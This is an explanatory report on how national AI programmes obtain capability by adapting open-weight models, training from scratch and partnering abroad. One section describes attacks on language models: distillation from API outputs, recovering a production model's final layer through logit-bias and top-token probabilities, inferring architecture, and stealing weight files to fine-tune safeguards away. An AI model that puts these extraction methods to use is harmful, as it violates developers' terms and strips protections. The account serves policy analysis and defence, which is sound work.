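# How frontier AI capability spreads to smaller national developers, and how their models can be copied

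## National AI developers and the ways a model can be copied

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, code and other output by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Companies in the United States and China build almost all frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. Dozens of other governments now fund national developers, which are government-backed companies, consortia and public bodies that build models outside those two countries. National developers learn a good deal from other developers' models, and others can learn from theirs in much the same ways. The methods depend on how a model is built and which parts of it outsiders can access.

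### How developers make a model, and who gets to hold it

A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's early Llama models had 32,000 tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-4 has about 100,000. At each step the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. The model computes the scores using its weights, the billions of numbers that set how strongly each unit in the network acts on the units after it. The general design of these networks is public knowledge, so most of what a developer has paid for is in the weights.

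Training sets a model's weights in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, the developer starts with random weights and a vast collection of text. The training software compares the model's prediction at each point with the token that follows and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. For leading models this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. The result is a base model, which continues a text fluently but is poor at following instructions.

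Post-training turns the base model into one people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects questions with good answers and adjusts the weights towards those answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and the training process rewards the better ones, based on human ratings or automatic checks of work such as arithmetic or code. Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, which works through the problem step by step before the final answer. Post-training needs much less computing power than pretraining but much more human labour. Another model's answers are especially useful at this stage because they can replace examples that people would otherwise have to write.

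A leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and its owner has to decide how much of it to release. A hosted model runs only on machines that the developer controls or rents. Customers use it through an app or through an API, an interface that accepts queries from their own software and sends back answers, and they never see the weights. Anyone may download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. These models are less open than the term suggests in ordinary software. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many releases leave out the training data and much of the code, so a user can modify the model but could not rebuild it. A developer also cannot take back a release, because even if a hosting site deletes its page, other people still have their downloaded copies.

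The choice between hosting a model and releasing its weights matters for copying because the developer of a hosted model can count queries, refuse customers and change what the API returns. The developer has no such control over weights stored on someone else's computer.

### Who the national developers are

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of sovereign AI projects. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, which presents the index, defines these as government-backed initiatives with an explicit tie to national strategic interests and material public investment in domestic computing power, models or data. The definition is broad, and only 32 per cent of the 185 projects in the index concern models. Another 59 per cent concern infrastructure such as data centres, and 9 per cent concern data.

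South Korea runs its model programme as a knockout competition, which began in June 2025 with government-owned chips among the prizes. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks* names the telecoms company SK Telecom, LG AI Research and the start-up Upstage as the three teams still competing for two final places. Switzerland's Apertus was trained from scratch, meaning that its developers started from random weights and did the pretraining themselves. Taiwan took a cheaper approach with TAIDE. A table of national models in the security publication Lawfare lists it as an adaptation of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 to local Chinese and English text, at a cost of $7.4 million.

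Countries in this position are also called "AI middle powers". Earlier writers used the term for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) drops the wealth requirement, partly because Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding rules for model providers in its sample. It defines a middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some leverage over how companies deploy models there, through its market, regional influence or regulation. A jurisdiction meets the first condition if, by 30 July 2026, no company headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the threshold for frontier models in California's Senate Bill 53. France and Canada are borderline cases because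 Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models, but outside estimates put both companies below the threshold.

SK Telecom's A.X K1 illustrates the gap. The CNAS index lists it as having 519 billion weights, with 33 billion active for any one token, and a training corpus of about 10 trillion tokens. Pretraining took about 73 days on between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips. A common rule of thumb, six operations per active weight per training token, puts the total at roughly 2 × 10^24 operations, about a fiftieth of the Californian threshold. Training compute is only a loose measure of what a model can do, though. A model that has learned from a stronger model's answers may well be better than its training compute suggests, which is one reason copying complicates any attempt to rank countries by their chips.

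### Three ways to copy a model

Someone can copy a model by training a new model on its outputs, computing some of its weights from its answers to queries, or obtaining its weight file. Researchers call the first two methods model extraction when they are done without permission.

Training one model on another model's outputs is called distillation. The model that supplies the answers is the teacher, and the model that trains on them is the student. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the unauthorised version. The copier sends prompts x₁ to x_N to the target model M, records each answer M(x), and adjusts the student M′ to minimise the total discrepancy between M′(x) and M(x) over those prompts. N cannot exceed the query budget, which is the number of prompts that the copier's money, accounts and luck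 in avoiding detection allow.

The copier needs access to the API, a query budget, some chips and a student model to train. The student is often an open-weight model that someone else has already pretrained, which removes the largest expense. The query budget can also be small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from state-of-the-art systems. The copier ends up with a model that has its own weights and resembles the teacher in the areas the queries covered, but may not elsewhere.

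*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways to judge how closely a copy resembles the original. Accuracy means the copy performs as well as the original on some range of tasks, and fidelity means it gives the same output for any input, mistakes included. In practice, a copy can be accurate without having high fidelity. A company that wants a good product cares about accuracy and would be glad to lose the original's errors, but someone who wants to rehearse attacks on the original in private needs fidelity.

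**Computing the parameters.** Carlini and colleagues recovered the weights of one layer. Just before a language model scores the tokens in its vocabulary, it holds an internal state of h numbers, where h, the model's width, is typically a few thousand. The last layer is a matrix W that turns those h numbers into one score per token, tens of thousands in all. Because each list of scores is computed from only h numbers, all the lists the model can produce lie in a space of h dimensions. If an attacker collects more than h lists and stacks them in a table, the number of independent directions in the table stops growing at h. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model used as a test case, it stopped at 2,048, the true width. A further decomposition of the same table yields W, up to a change of coordinates.

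Commercial APIs returned the probabilities of only a few top tokens, but they also let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers could use these two features to reconstruct the full list of scores. For under $20, they recovered the entire last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage.

This method needs an API that reveals probabilities, and it recovers only one matrix, which cannot generate text by itself. It has also become harder to use, because OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers warned them. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests what can still be learned when the API reveals only the probability of the token it has just produced. Across 32 open models, its method estimated the width with an average error of 23 per cent and, in models above three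 billion weights, the total number of weights with an error of about 53 per cent. For models with billions of weights, this took more than 200 billion tokens of queries, which would cost more than $200,000 at an illustrative price of a dollar per million tokens. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) has theoretical results for a simplified setting, but Zhao and colleagues judge complete recovery impractical for models with billions of weights. A smaller developer whose API still offers the features that OpenAI and Google restricted would presumably be vulnerable to the cheap 2024 method.

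**Obtaining the weight file** requires no queries to the model and no training. The copier needs a way into the developer's systems, an insider or a leak, and then enough hardware to run the model. The copier gets an exact copy, can run it where the developer can't monitor it, and can fine-tune the safeguards away. At one byte per weight, A.X K1 would take up about half a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights as of December 2025.

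Stealing A.X K1 would make little sense, however, because SK Telecom has published the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, modification and redistribution. Theft is a problem for developers who keep their weights private, but many national developers publish theirs.

### Permission, scale and the double position

Distillation is a legitimate technique, and frontier companies routinely use it to turn their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls the method widely used and legitimate, though it also accuses three Chinese laboratories of abusing it. The US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA acknowledged the same in their September 2026 warning about Chinese companies, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based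 AI distillation campaigns*. The training computation is the same whether or not the owner of the original model has agreed to it.

The dispute is over permission and scale. Anthropic objects to fraudulent accounts, breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions, and the volume of requests. A single request for expert data analysis looks like any other customer's, but tens of thousands of variations on it, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts and aimed at one narrow ability, look different. Anthropic is a party to the dispute, and sellers write their own terms of service. If 1,000 good examples can be enough to improve a student model, a developer could also break those terms without generating industrial-scale traffic.

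National developers can build on other developers' models, and others can build on or copy theirs. Taiwan built TAIDE from another developer's model, then released it openly for others to build on. In November 2026, LG AI Research made the API for its K-EXAONE 2.5 model free to any developer, company or research institute that registers for a key. *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, the model performed about as well as leading Chinese open-weight models on tasks that involve planning and using tools. Free access is a good way to attract users, but it also means that anyone trying to copy the model by collecting its answers doesn't have to pay for queries.

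The large extraction campaigns on public record targeted US companies, so the evidence for smaller developers comes mainly from laboratory experiments. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes one on embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers that search engines can compare. The researchers bought outputs from OpenAI and Canada's Cohere through their APIs and used them to train "student" models, starting from BERT, a small, freely available older model. The students mimicked both companies' products accurately and cheaply. Embedding models are far simpler to imitate than chatbots, but Cohere's smaller size gave it no protection. Training one student on both companies' models at once also gave promising results, so a model may be worth querying even when it is not the best available.

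## How frontier capability reaches a national programme

Most of what a national developer needs to build a model comes from abroad. Some developers adapt a model that a foreign company has released. Others train their own, using published methods, foreign chips and text that stronger models helped to write. Governments also sign agreements with foreign laboratories, recruit overseas and share computing power with other countries. A typical programme combines several of these routes, and each makes it dependent on others.

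CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports 184 sovereign AI projects (185 in the online index) in 67 countries in mid-2026, up from one in January 2023. Infrastructure makes up 59 per cent of all projects but 80 per cent of those launched in the first half of 2026. Spending is more concentrated than the projects are. CNAS attributes about 90 per cent of disclosed spending to ten countries, and nearly two-thirds to the United Arab Emirates and Japan, though its totals mix announced plans with money that governments have already spent.

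### Adapting an open-weight model

To adapt a base model, a developer downloads the weights and trains them further on local text and on examples of the answers it wants. This takes far fewer chips than pretraining, which is why Taiwan's TAIDE cost so little. The developer can then run the model on its own machines without sending queries to a foreign company, but it still relies on the base model's developer for the licence terms and for the next, better base.

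Of the roughly 63 model projects in the index, 25 disclose a base model, and 14 of those use Meta's Llama. CNAS ranks France's Mistral and Google's Gemma joint second, and classes three-fifths of the foreign bases as American. Chinese models were rarely used before 2025 but now appear in six countries. Projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates use Alibaba's Qwen, and Kazakhstan built its AlemLLM with the Chinese company 01.AI.

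The shift towards China has gone much further among ordinary developers, at least in South Korea. The think tank Rockbridge Network Korea examined 1,845 models that Korea-based accounts published between January and August 2026 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. According to The Korea Times' *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models*, 49.3 per cent were built on Chinese models, 35.9 per cent on American and 14.9 per cent on Korean. The Chinese share was 1.2 per cent in 2023 and 22 per cent in 2025. Qwen alone is the base for 864 of the models, helped by its low price, range of sizes and support for 119 languages.

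The CNAS index covers government-backed projects since 2023, some of which chose a base model before Chinese models were a serious option. The Korean count includes anything a local account uploaded this year, and an industry official told The Korea Times that Qwen's rise partly reflects lightweight experiments. Still, government projects hire from the same pool of engineers, so Llama's lead in the index will probably shrink.

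Translation in the Swiss canton of Ticino is one example of how much adaptation can improve a model. The canton's staff translate confidential documents between Italian, German, French and several other languages, and may have to remove personal details by hand before using an online tool. The canton's supplier, Artificialy, took the smaller version of Apertus, which has 8 billion weights, and trained it on increasingly selective translation data, finishing with human translations and feedback. EPFL, one of the universities behind Apertus, reports the results of the company's own tests in *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*. The small model scored 90 per cent before this training and 94 per cent after it. The version with 70 billion weights scored 92 per cent and Meta's Llama Scout 91.4 per cent.

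A four-point improvement on a narrow task was therefore enough to put a small model ahead of one almost nine times its size. This does not show that Apertus is a better base than Meta's Llama Scout, because the small Apertus was slightly behind before it was tuned, and EPFL mentions no equivalent tuning of Llama Scout. The canton's case also suggests that a customer who adapts a model can change bases without much trouble, since Artificialy's translation tool previously ran on Mistral AI's Mixtral.

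Adaptation is cheap because the base model already has most of the ability that the task requires. Training on translations will not teach a model to program. Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that the original 70-billion-weight version of Apertus is well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy puts the first release about two years behind the best US models of its day. He told Ibrahim that catching up would take new training cycles, more computing capacity and more investment.

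A developer that adapts an existing model also inherits the effects of its training data and design choices. If the original company has not disclosed the training data, nobody downstream can check whether it was lawful or what biases it carried. Korean industry officials warn that this could make strict safety and compliance rules hard to meet. The design choices are difficult to undo. SK Telecom gave A.X K1 a vocabulary of 163,840 tokens to cover Korean, English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, whereas a company that adapts Llama normally starts with Meta's vocabulary.

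### Training from scratch with published methods

CNAS puts models trained from scratch at about 40 per cent of all model projects, a new high. It finds that their number has roughly doubled every year. The online index lists 21 such models among about 63 projects, which is closer to a third. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion weights. Governments fund these models largely because they worry that foreign providers may cut off their access.

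A developer starting from random weights can still take much of the recipe from the research literature, as SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) makes clear. The company used a memory-saving design that China's DeepSeek had published, and DeepSeek's software for passing data between chips. It also had to choose a learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, and a batch size, the amount of text the model reads between steps. Finding good values by trial and error at full scale would be ruinously expensive. SK Telecom instead put its planned computing budget C, in arithmetic operations, into formulas from earlier research on models of the same type:

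maximum learning rate = 1.1576 × C^(−0.1529)

batch size in tokens = 0.0694 × C^(0.3644)

For C of about 2.5 × 10^24, the formulas give a learning rate of 0.000215 and a batch size of 54 million tokens. SK Telecom used 0.00021 and 64 million, and later raised the batch size to 75 million when it added chips.

Other parts of the work are harder to transfer. DeepSeek's communication software works best with network features that cloud services provide unevenly, and in SK Telecom's early tests each chip reached only 95 trillion operations per second. Dividing the model among the chips differently nearly tripled the speed, and further changes brought it to 302 trillion, still well below the planned 384 trillion. The company compensated by increasing the number of chips from 1,024 to 1,536. Switzerland's developers also had technical problems. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues,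 2025) describes a bug in Nvidia's driver that made performance unpredictable and a fault in the Linux kernel that crashed machines. Completely fixing one memory problem required a new driver, which the team could not have obtained from reading published work.

### What a from-scratch model costs

The computing cost of A.X K1 is easy to estimate. In the six-operation rule of thumb, two operations compute the prediction and four work out how the weight should change. The rule counts only active weights, because A.X K1 keeps most of its weights in groups called experts and sends each token to only a few. Applied to its 33 billion active weights and 10 trillion tokens, the rule gives:

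6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2 × 10^24 operations

SK Telecom expanded to 1,536 chips after only several days, so counting the full number for all 73 days of pretraining gives an upper limit:

1,536 chips × 73 days × 24 hours ≈ 2.7 million chip-hours

At 302 trillion operations per second, the job would have needed only about 1.8 million chip-hours. Most of the difference presumably comes from slow running at the start, interruptions, and operations that the rule of thumb ignores.

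Chip rental prices rose sharply during 2026. The cloud company Nebius raised its H200 rate to $5.40 an hour on 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*, and at that rate 2.7 million chip-hours cost about $14.5 million. SK Telecom trained the model in late 2025, when chips were much cheaper. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports a 160 per cent rise in H200 rents during 2026, and market figures from the investor Tunguz imply a price of about $2.03 an hour in early March, at which the same chip-hours would cost about $5.5 million. SK Telecom procured its own chips and has not said what they cost, so these figures estimate what someone else would pay to repeat the run.

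A budget also has to cover failed runs, small-scale experiments, post-training, data and staff. The main pretraining run for Apertus used about 6 million chip-hours, not counting failures, downtime or early performance problems. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that a repeat would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours, which is nearly half as much again. Data can cost more than computing. In *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, a report for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Kan, Wang and Patel (2026) say the South Korean government spent about $45 million on data in the first round of its competition, mostly on books, news articles and broadcasts for all the teams to share. They put the entire computing cost of another Korean model, Motif 3, at about $15 million, including experiments.

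| Model | Active weights | Pretraining tokens | Operations by the rule of thumb | Chips and duration | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K1 | 33 billion | 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10^24 | Up to 1,536 H200s, 73 days | At most 2.7 million |
| A.X K2 | 33 billion | 8.2 trillion | 1.6 × 10^24 | 512 B200s, 70 days | 0.86 million |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2,048 to 4,096 GH200s, several months | About 6 million, without failures |

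The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes SK Telecom's next model, a larger network than A.X K1 with the same number of active weights, trained on fewer but better tokens with a newer Nvidia chip. At Nebius's October rate of $8.50 an hour for a B200, the run would cost about $7.3 million, half the equivalent figure for A.X K1, and the model scores more than 30 points higher on some tests. A government could therefore pretrain a respectable model, though not a leading one, for no more than the cost of a few kilometres of motorway.

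### What Switzerland got for its money

Training Apertus took roughly three times as many operations as training A.X K1, partly because all 70 billion of its weights are active for every token. But its developers, ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, can account for everything in it. They filtered out personal information and excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, applying opt-outs as of January 2025 even to text collected years earlier. They also used a training objective that stops the model from learning long passages word for word, even passages it has seen 128 times. About 40 per cent of the pretraining text is in languages other than English, and the corpus covers 1,811 languages.

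That care reduces the model's performance. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, whose SEA-LION project has adapted Apertus for South-East Asian languages, told Ibrahim that a truly open-source model loses general capability because it has to do without some data. AI Singapore chose Apertus anyway because researchers can see exactly what went into it. Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year, but downloads are a poor measure of use. Its community lead knows of at least 70 deployments by other organisations and more than 100 derivative models. The Zurich agency Liip tested Apertus for answering citizens' questions but has not yet used it in a client project, mainly because too much of what it writes isn't supported by the source documents.

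EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* announced a new version of the model in July 2026, with image and audio understanding and better reasoning. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said that Apertus was "not about competing with frontier models". Because it was trained from scratch, it instead gives later users a base with a known history, which an adapted model cannot do. Ticino's staff would probably get decent translations from a tuned Llama too, but the canton's head of systems cited the origin of the training data as an important reason for choosing Apertus.

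### Using stronger models to write and grade training data

Even when a developer trains a model from scratch, other models may have generated or selected much of its training data. This is the permitted form of distillation, in which the developer uses prompts, documents and chip time to produce training examples.

SK Telecom used a group of open models, including some of its own, to write training material for A.X K1. The models rewrote difficult documents as step-by-step reasoning or as sequences of actions for an AI agent. They also wrote explanations of topics taken from textbooks and real user queries, which SK Telecom said was meant to draw out knowledge stored in the models. For A.X K2, it generated new material with stronger open models. The fine-tuning set for A.X K2 has about nine million examples, nearly three-quarters of them with reasoning traces.

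Developers can use models both to write training text and to grade it. SK Telecom had about 16.2 trillion tokens available for A.X K2, twice what it could train on. A large model labelled a sample of documents, and the company trained a small model to imitate those labels. The small model, which took less compute to run, then scored the whole collection from 0 to 4 for educational value and difficulty. SK Telecom kept the better documents and saved the hardest for later in training. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report*, the largest part of the English web text came from a collection that Nvidia had already assembled.

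Because the teachers have open weights, no foreign company can count or block the queries. The developer still depends on the teachers' licences, and its own model may inherit their errors. It also needs a supply of better teachers. A.X K2 would have had less to learn if SK Telecom had reused the teachers from A.X K1. Using a hosted model's answers in breach of its owner's terms gives access to stronger teachers.

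### Chips and foreign-built data centres

Adapted and from-scratch models both need chips, and outside China the chips are nearly always American. CNAS finds Nvidia chips in 45 per cent of all the infrastructure projects it tracks. More than three-fifths of infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and in four-fifths of those at least one partner is a US company. The share with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31 to 37 per cent since April 2026, although some of these projects may have undisclosed partners.

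Nvidia now sells whole facilities, called "AI factories", that combine chips, networking and software. Some are ready within 90 days. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford survey, found such projects in 25 countries. The local partner is often a telephone company, which runs the machines and keeps the data in the country. For many local developers this is their first real access to AI chips.

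The buyer gains control over where its data sits and who operates the building, but not over the supply of chips. US export controls delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, and switching from Nvidia to a rival such as AMD would mean rewriting a lot of code. Even South Korea, which has world-class memory-chip makers, has no domestic AI processor that can compete with Nvidia's on scale or software.

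Microsoft, Google and Amazon offer several arrangements for governments that would rather rent. In the simplest, the American company runs the service and the customer can hold the encryption keys. In a second, used in France, local companies run services built on Google's and Microsoft's technology, to keep the data out of reach of US legal requests. A third has no connection to the provider's global network and suits defence and intelligence agencies. The more isolated versions are better protected against a foreign order to hand over data or cut off service, but they cost more and are harder to run.

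Chips already in the country are harder to take away than a cloud account. A government that owns 1,536 of them can finish its training run even if US policy changes partway through. It is still vulnerable when it needs to order more chips or get driver updates like the ones the Swiss engineers were waiting for.

### Partnerships with foreign laboratories

Through OpenAI for Countries, launched in May 2025, partner governments get versions of ChatGPT adapted to local languages and public services, and sometimes domestic data centres to run them in. They don't own the underlying model and can't inspect it or retrain it independently. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 18 initiatives under OpenAI for Countries as of June 2026. About half involve Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, and six concern only education. Governments without much capital may provide data instead of money, as Iceland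 did in an agreement on preserving its language.

An agreement with a frontier laboratory is the quickest way to get frontier capability into a ministry, but also the easiest to lose. OpenAI, for example, shelved its Stargate project in the United Kingdom on its own initiative. The customer also learns little about building models, because the laboratory keeps the weights and the methods.

The Chinese company 01.AI gave Kazakhstan direct technical support for AlemLLM, reportedly using its own proprietary base model. Working with an experienced laboratory should teach local engineers things that papers leave out, such as how to recover from a failed run. But if the base model is proprietary, Kazakhstan may need 01.AI's help or consent for the next version, and it has less choice than a country that adapts a model anyone can download.

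### Hiring

People who have trained large models have much of that unwritten knowledge, so recruiting them ought to be an efficient way to acquire it. A programme need not recruit many people. Motif has fewer than 30 employees, and the Apertus report names about 100 contributors and advisers.

Money alone may not attract overseas talent. South Korea offered each of its five original teams about $1.4 million to recruit from abroad, and according to Kan and colleagues only Upstage accepted. They do not say why the others declined. The sum would not pay for many people at American salaries, and some of the companies had been training language models since before ChatGPT and may have felt they already had the staff they needed. Hiring creates less dependence than the other routes, because a recruit's knowledge doesn't need a licence renewal, but a country can lose that knowledge just as easily.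 Motif, which has lost its government support, may have to leave South Korea to find capital and chips.

### Pooling compute between countries

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI policy site, makes the economic case for countries to train a model jointly. It compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Training is a large fixed cost however many people use the result, so several countries can split it. Each can then run the finished model on its own machines, at a scale that suits its demand.

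The hardware may be within reach. The United States has nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power, China 15 per cent and Europe 5 per cent, but a single training run needs only a small part of the total. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 chips. If they ran as fast as SK Telecom's H200s, they could reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 160 days. They would be slower, because efficiency falls as clusters grow. Training for Apertus ran at 80 per cent of ideal efficiency on 4,096 chips.

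But no one else could use the machine during those 160 days, and that is a harder problem than the arithmetic. Apertus already takes a significant share of Switzerland's public computing resources, and its community lead acknowledges that the allocation is controversial. Several governments would have to agree on whose researchers wait, whose languages get priority and who may release the weights.

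Existing collaborations are more modest. The Trillion Parameter Consortium brings together supercomputing centres, including American ones, to develop large models for science. France's national computing agency and the University of Bristol are working on federated learning, in which each site trains on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model. This would ease worries about sending sensitive data abroad, but training would then depend on slow long-distance links. SK Telecom's training was sensitive even to the network inside its own cluster, so federated learning seems better suited to specialised models than to frontier pretraining. According to the article, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who moved to the United States years ago, so the number who could join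 a joint project is certainly smaller.

### Whether adaptation is sovereignty enough

For most governments with model projects, sovereignty means being able to run, change and govern a model at home without a foreign company's API. They can achieve this by adapting an existing open-weight model. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) argues that governments should fund adaptation and the surrounding tools, data and skills, because national models built from scratch soon become obsolete and most of the economic value comes from using AI. Ukraine's acting digital minister, Oleksandr Bornyakov, writes in the foreword that "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer", and Ukraine has chosen Google's Gemma as the base for its national model.

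The institute acknowledges a risk of lock-in. A model may come bundled with a particular cloud, as when Huawei markets DeepSeek with its cloud services in South Africa, or it may work best on particular chips. The institute proposes building enough local skill and shared tooling to change models when necessary. Ticino's move from Mixtral to Apertus suggests that this is realistic for a translation service. A country that had built hundreds of services around one model family would find switching harder.

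Kan and colleagues think that adapting other developers' models leaves a country too exposed to losing access. Licences are tightening, and a company that earns more than $20 million a year from hosting models now needs a separate agreement with China's Moonshot to offer Kimi K3. Laboratories that release weights today may stop. A ministry that has to keep its data on its own premises could then be left in 2028 with a model from 2027 and no legal way to get a better one. The paper also cites the temporary US ban on Anthropic's Fable 5, although that affected a hosted model and could not have disabled weights already downloaded. They argue that a country can fully remove the risk only by pretraining its own model and running it on its own chips.

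How much this matters depends on how quickly an old model stops being good enough. Ticino could keep translating residence permits with today's Apertus for years, but a cyber-defence agency facing attackers with newer models would need a replacement much sooner. The low cost of training, at $5 million to $15 million in chip time per run, also weakens the institute's complaint about waste. A middle-sized country can afford to keep a pretraining team in practice as insurance, even if most of its ministries use adapted foreign models.

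That insurance is more limited than Kan and colleagues suggest. SK Telecom trained both of its models from random weights, but it still relied on Nvidia for the chips, on DeepSeek for parts of the design and on other companies' open models for some of the training data. If foreign laboratories stopped releasing weights, South Korea could still train a model, but it would have to use the same open models as before to produce that part of the training data.

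## How far national models trail the frontier, and why states keep building them

As training gets cheaper, a national developer with a fixed budget can build a better model every year. The leading companies can too, so smaller developers can keep improving without catching up. How much the remaining gap matters depends on what a government wants the model for and whether it can count on getting a better one from abroad.

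### Why cheaper training does not close the gap

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the process with two functions. Hardware price performance, f_h, converts an investment of i dollars into a number of arithmetic operations. Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, converts those operations into performance p, a direct measurement such as how accurately a model predicts text. Combining the two gives:

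p = f_a(f_h(i))

Engineers keep improving both chips and algorithms, so the same investment yields higher performance each year. Pilz and colleagues separate two results of this. The first is the access effect: a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can afford it. For example, training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The second is the performance effect: all developers, rich or poor, get more performance from the same budget.

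A small example shows how both effects can hold at once. Suppose a model gains one point whenever the effective computing behind it doubles. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result about every eight months. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that chip performance per dollar doubles about every two years. Together these give four doublings every two years, three from algorithms and one from chips, so the cost of a given result falls by a factor of four each year. If one developer spends $640 million on every model and another spends $10 million, the first spends 64 times as much. That is six doublings, so its models are six points better.

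| Year | Cost of a 10-point model | Score for $640 million | Score for $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $640 million | 10 | 4 |
| 1 | $160 million | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | $40 million | 14 | 8 |
| 3 | $10 million | 16 | 10 |

By year 3, the smaller developer can build the model that only its rival could build in year 0. By then the rival has reached 16 points, and the smaller developer will need another three years to gain any ability that requires 16 points.

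The delay in the example stays at three years only because both budgets are fixed, whereas the leaders' actual budgets are growing. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Even if the richer developer in the example only doubled its spending every year, it would gain three points a year and reach 19 by year 3. The smaller developer would need another four and a half years to reach 19.

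Pilz and colleagues also consider what happens when developers share their improvements unequally. Frontier companies publish much less about their methods than they did in 2019, so they keep some efficiency gains to themselves. Releasing weights and designs spreads efficiency gains to other developers, which is partly why SK Telecom could pretrain A.X K1 so cheaply.

For some uses, extra capability also stops mattering much beyond a certain point. Programs could read handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy by the early 2000s, and later improvements made little practical difference. But in direct competition, such as financial trading, even a small lead can matter a lot. Cyber defence is closer to trading than to Ticino's translations, because defenders compete directly with attackers.

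### The lag in months

A government that adapts someone else's model can start from the best open-weight model, so the shortest lag it can hope for is the gap between that model and the best closed one.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 had since reached 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro had been only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, but the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

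Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months from January to late May 2026. It used a lenient test, which counts an open model as having caught up once the closed model is no longer significantly better on Epoch AI's index, given the scores' margins of error. If the open model has to score higher outright, the average rises to six months. Epoch AI had previously found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, compared the length of the tasks that models can complete and found a lag of 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

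These figures are probably too low for planning. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are not public, and closed developers do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison based on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of roughly 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the historical lag at 6 to 18 months. A ministry deciding what its staff will be able to use should assume a lag of at least six months, plus the time it takes to adapt and install the model.

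A government also needs enough hardware to run a large open model. The file for Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for running it lists at least 64 chips. The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used combination of tests, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. A small government office with one server is therefore much further behind the frontier than the headline estimates suggest.

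### What Kimi K3 could do in a cyberattack

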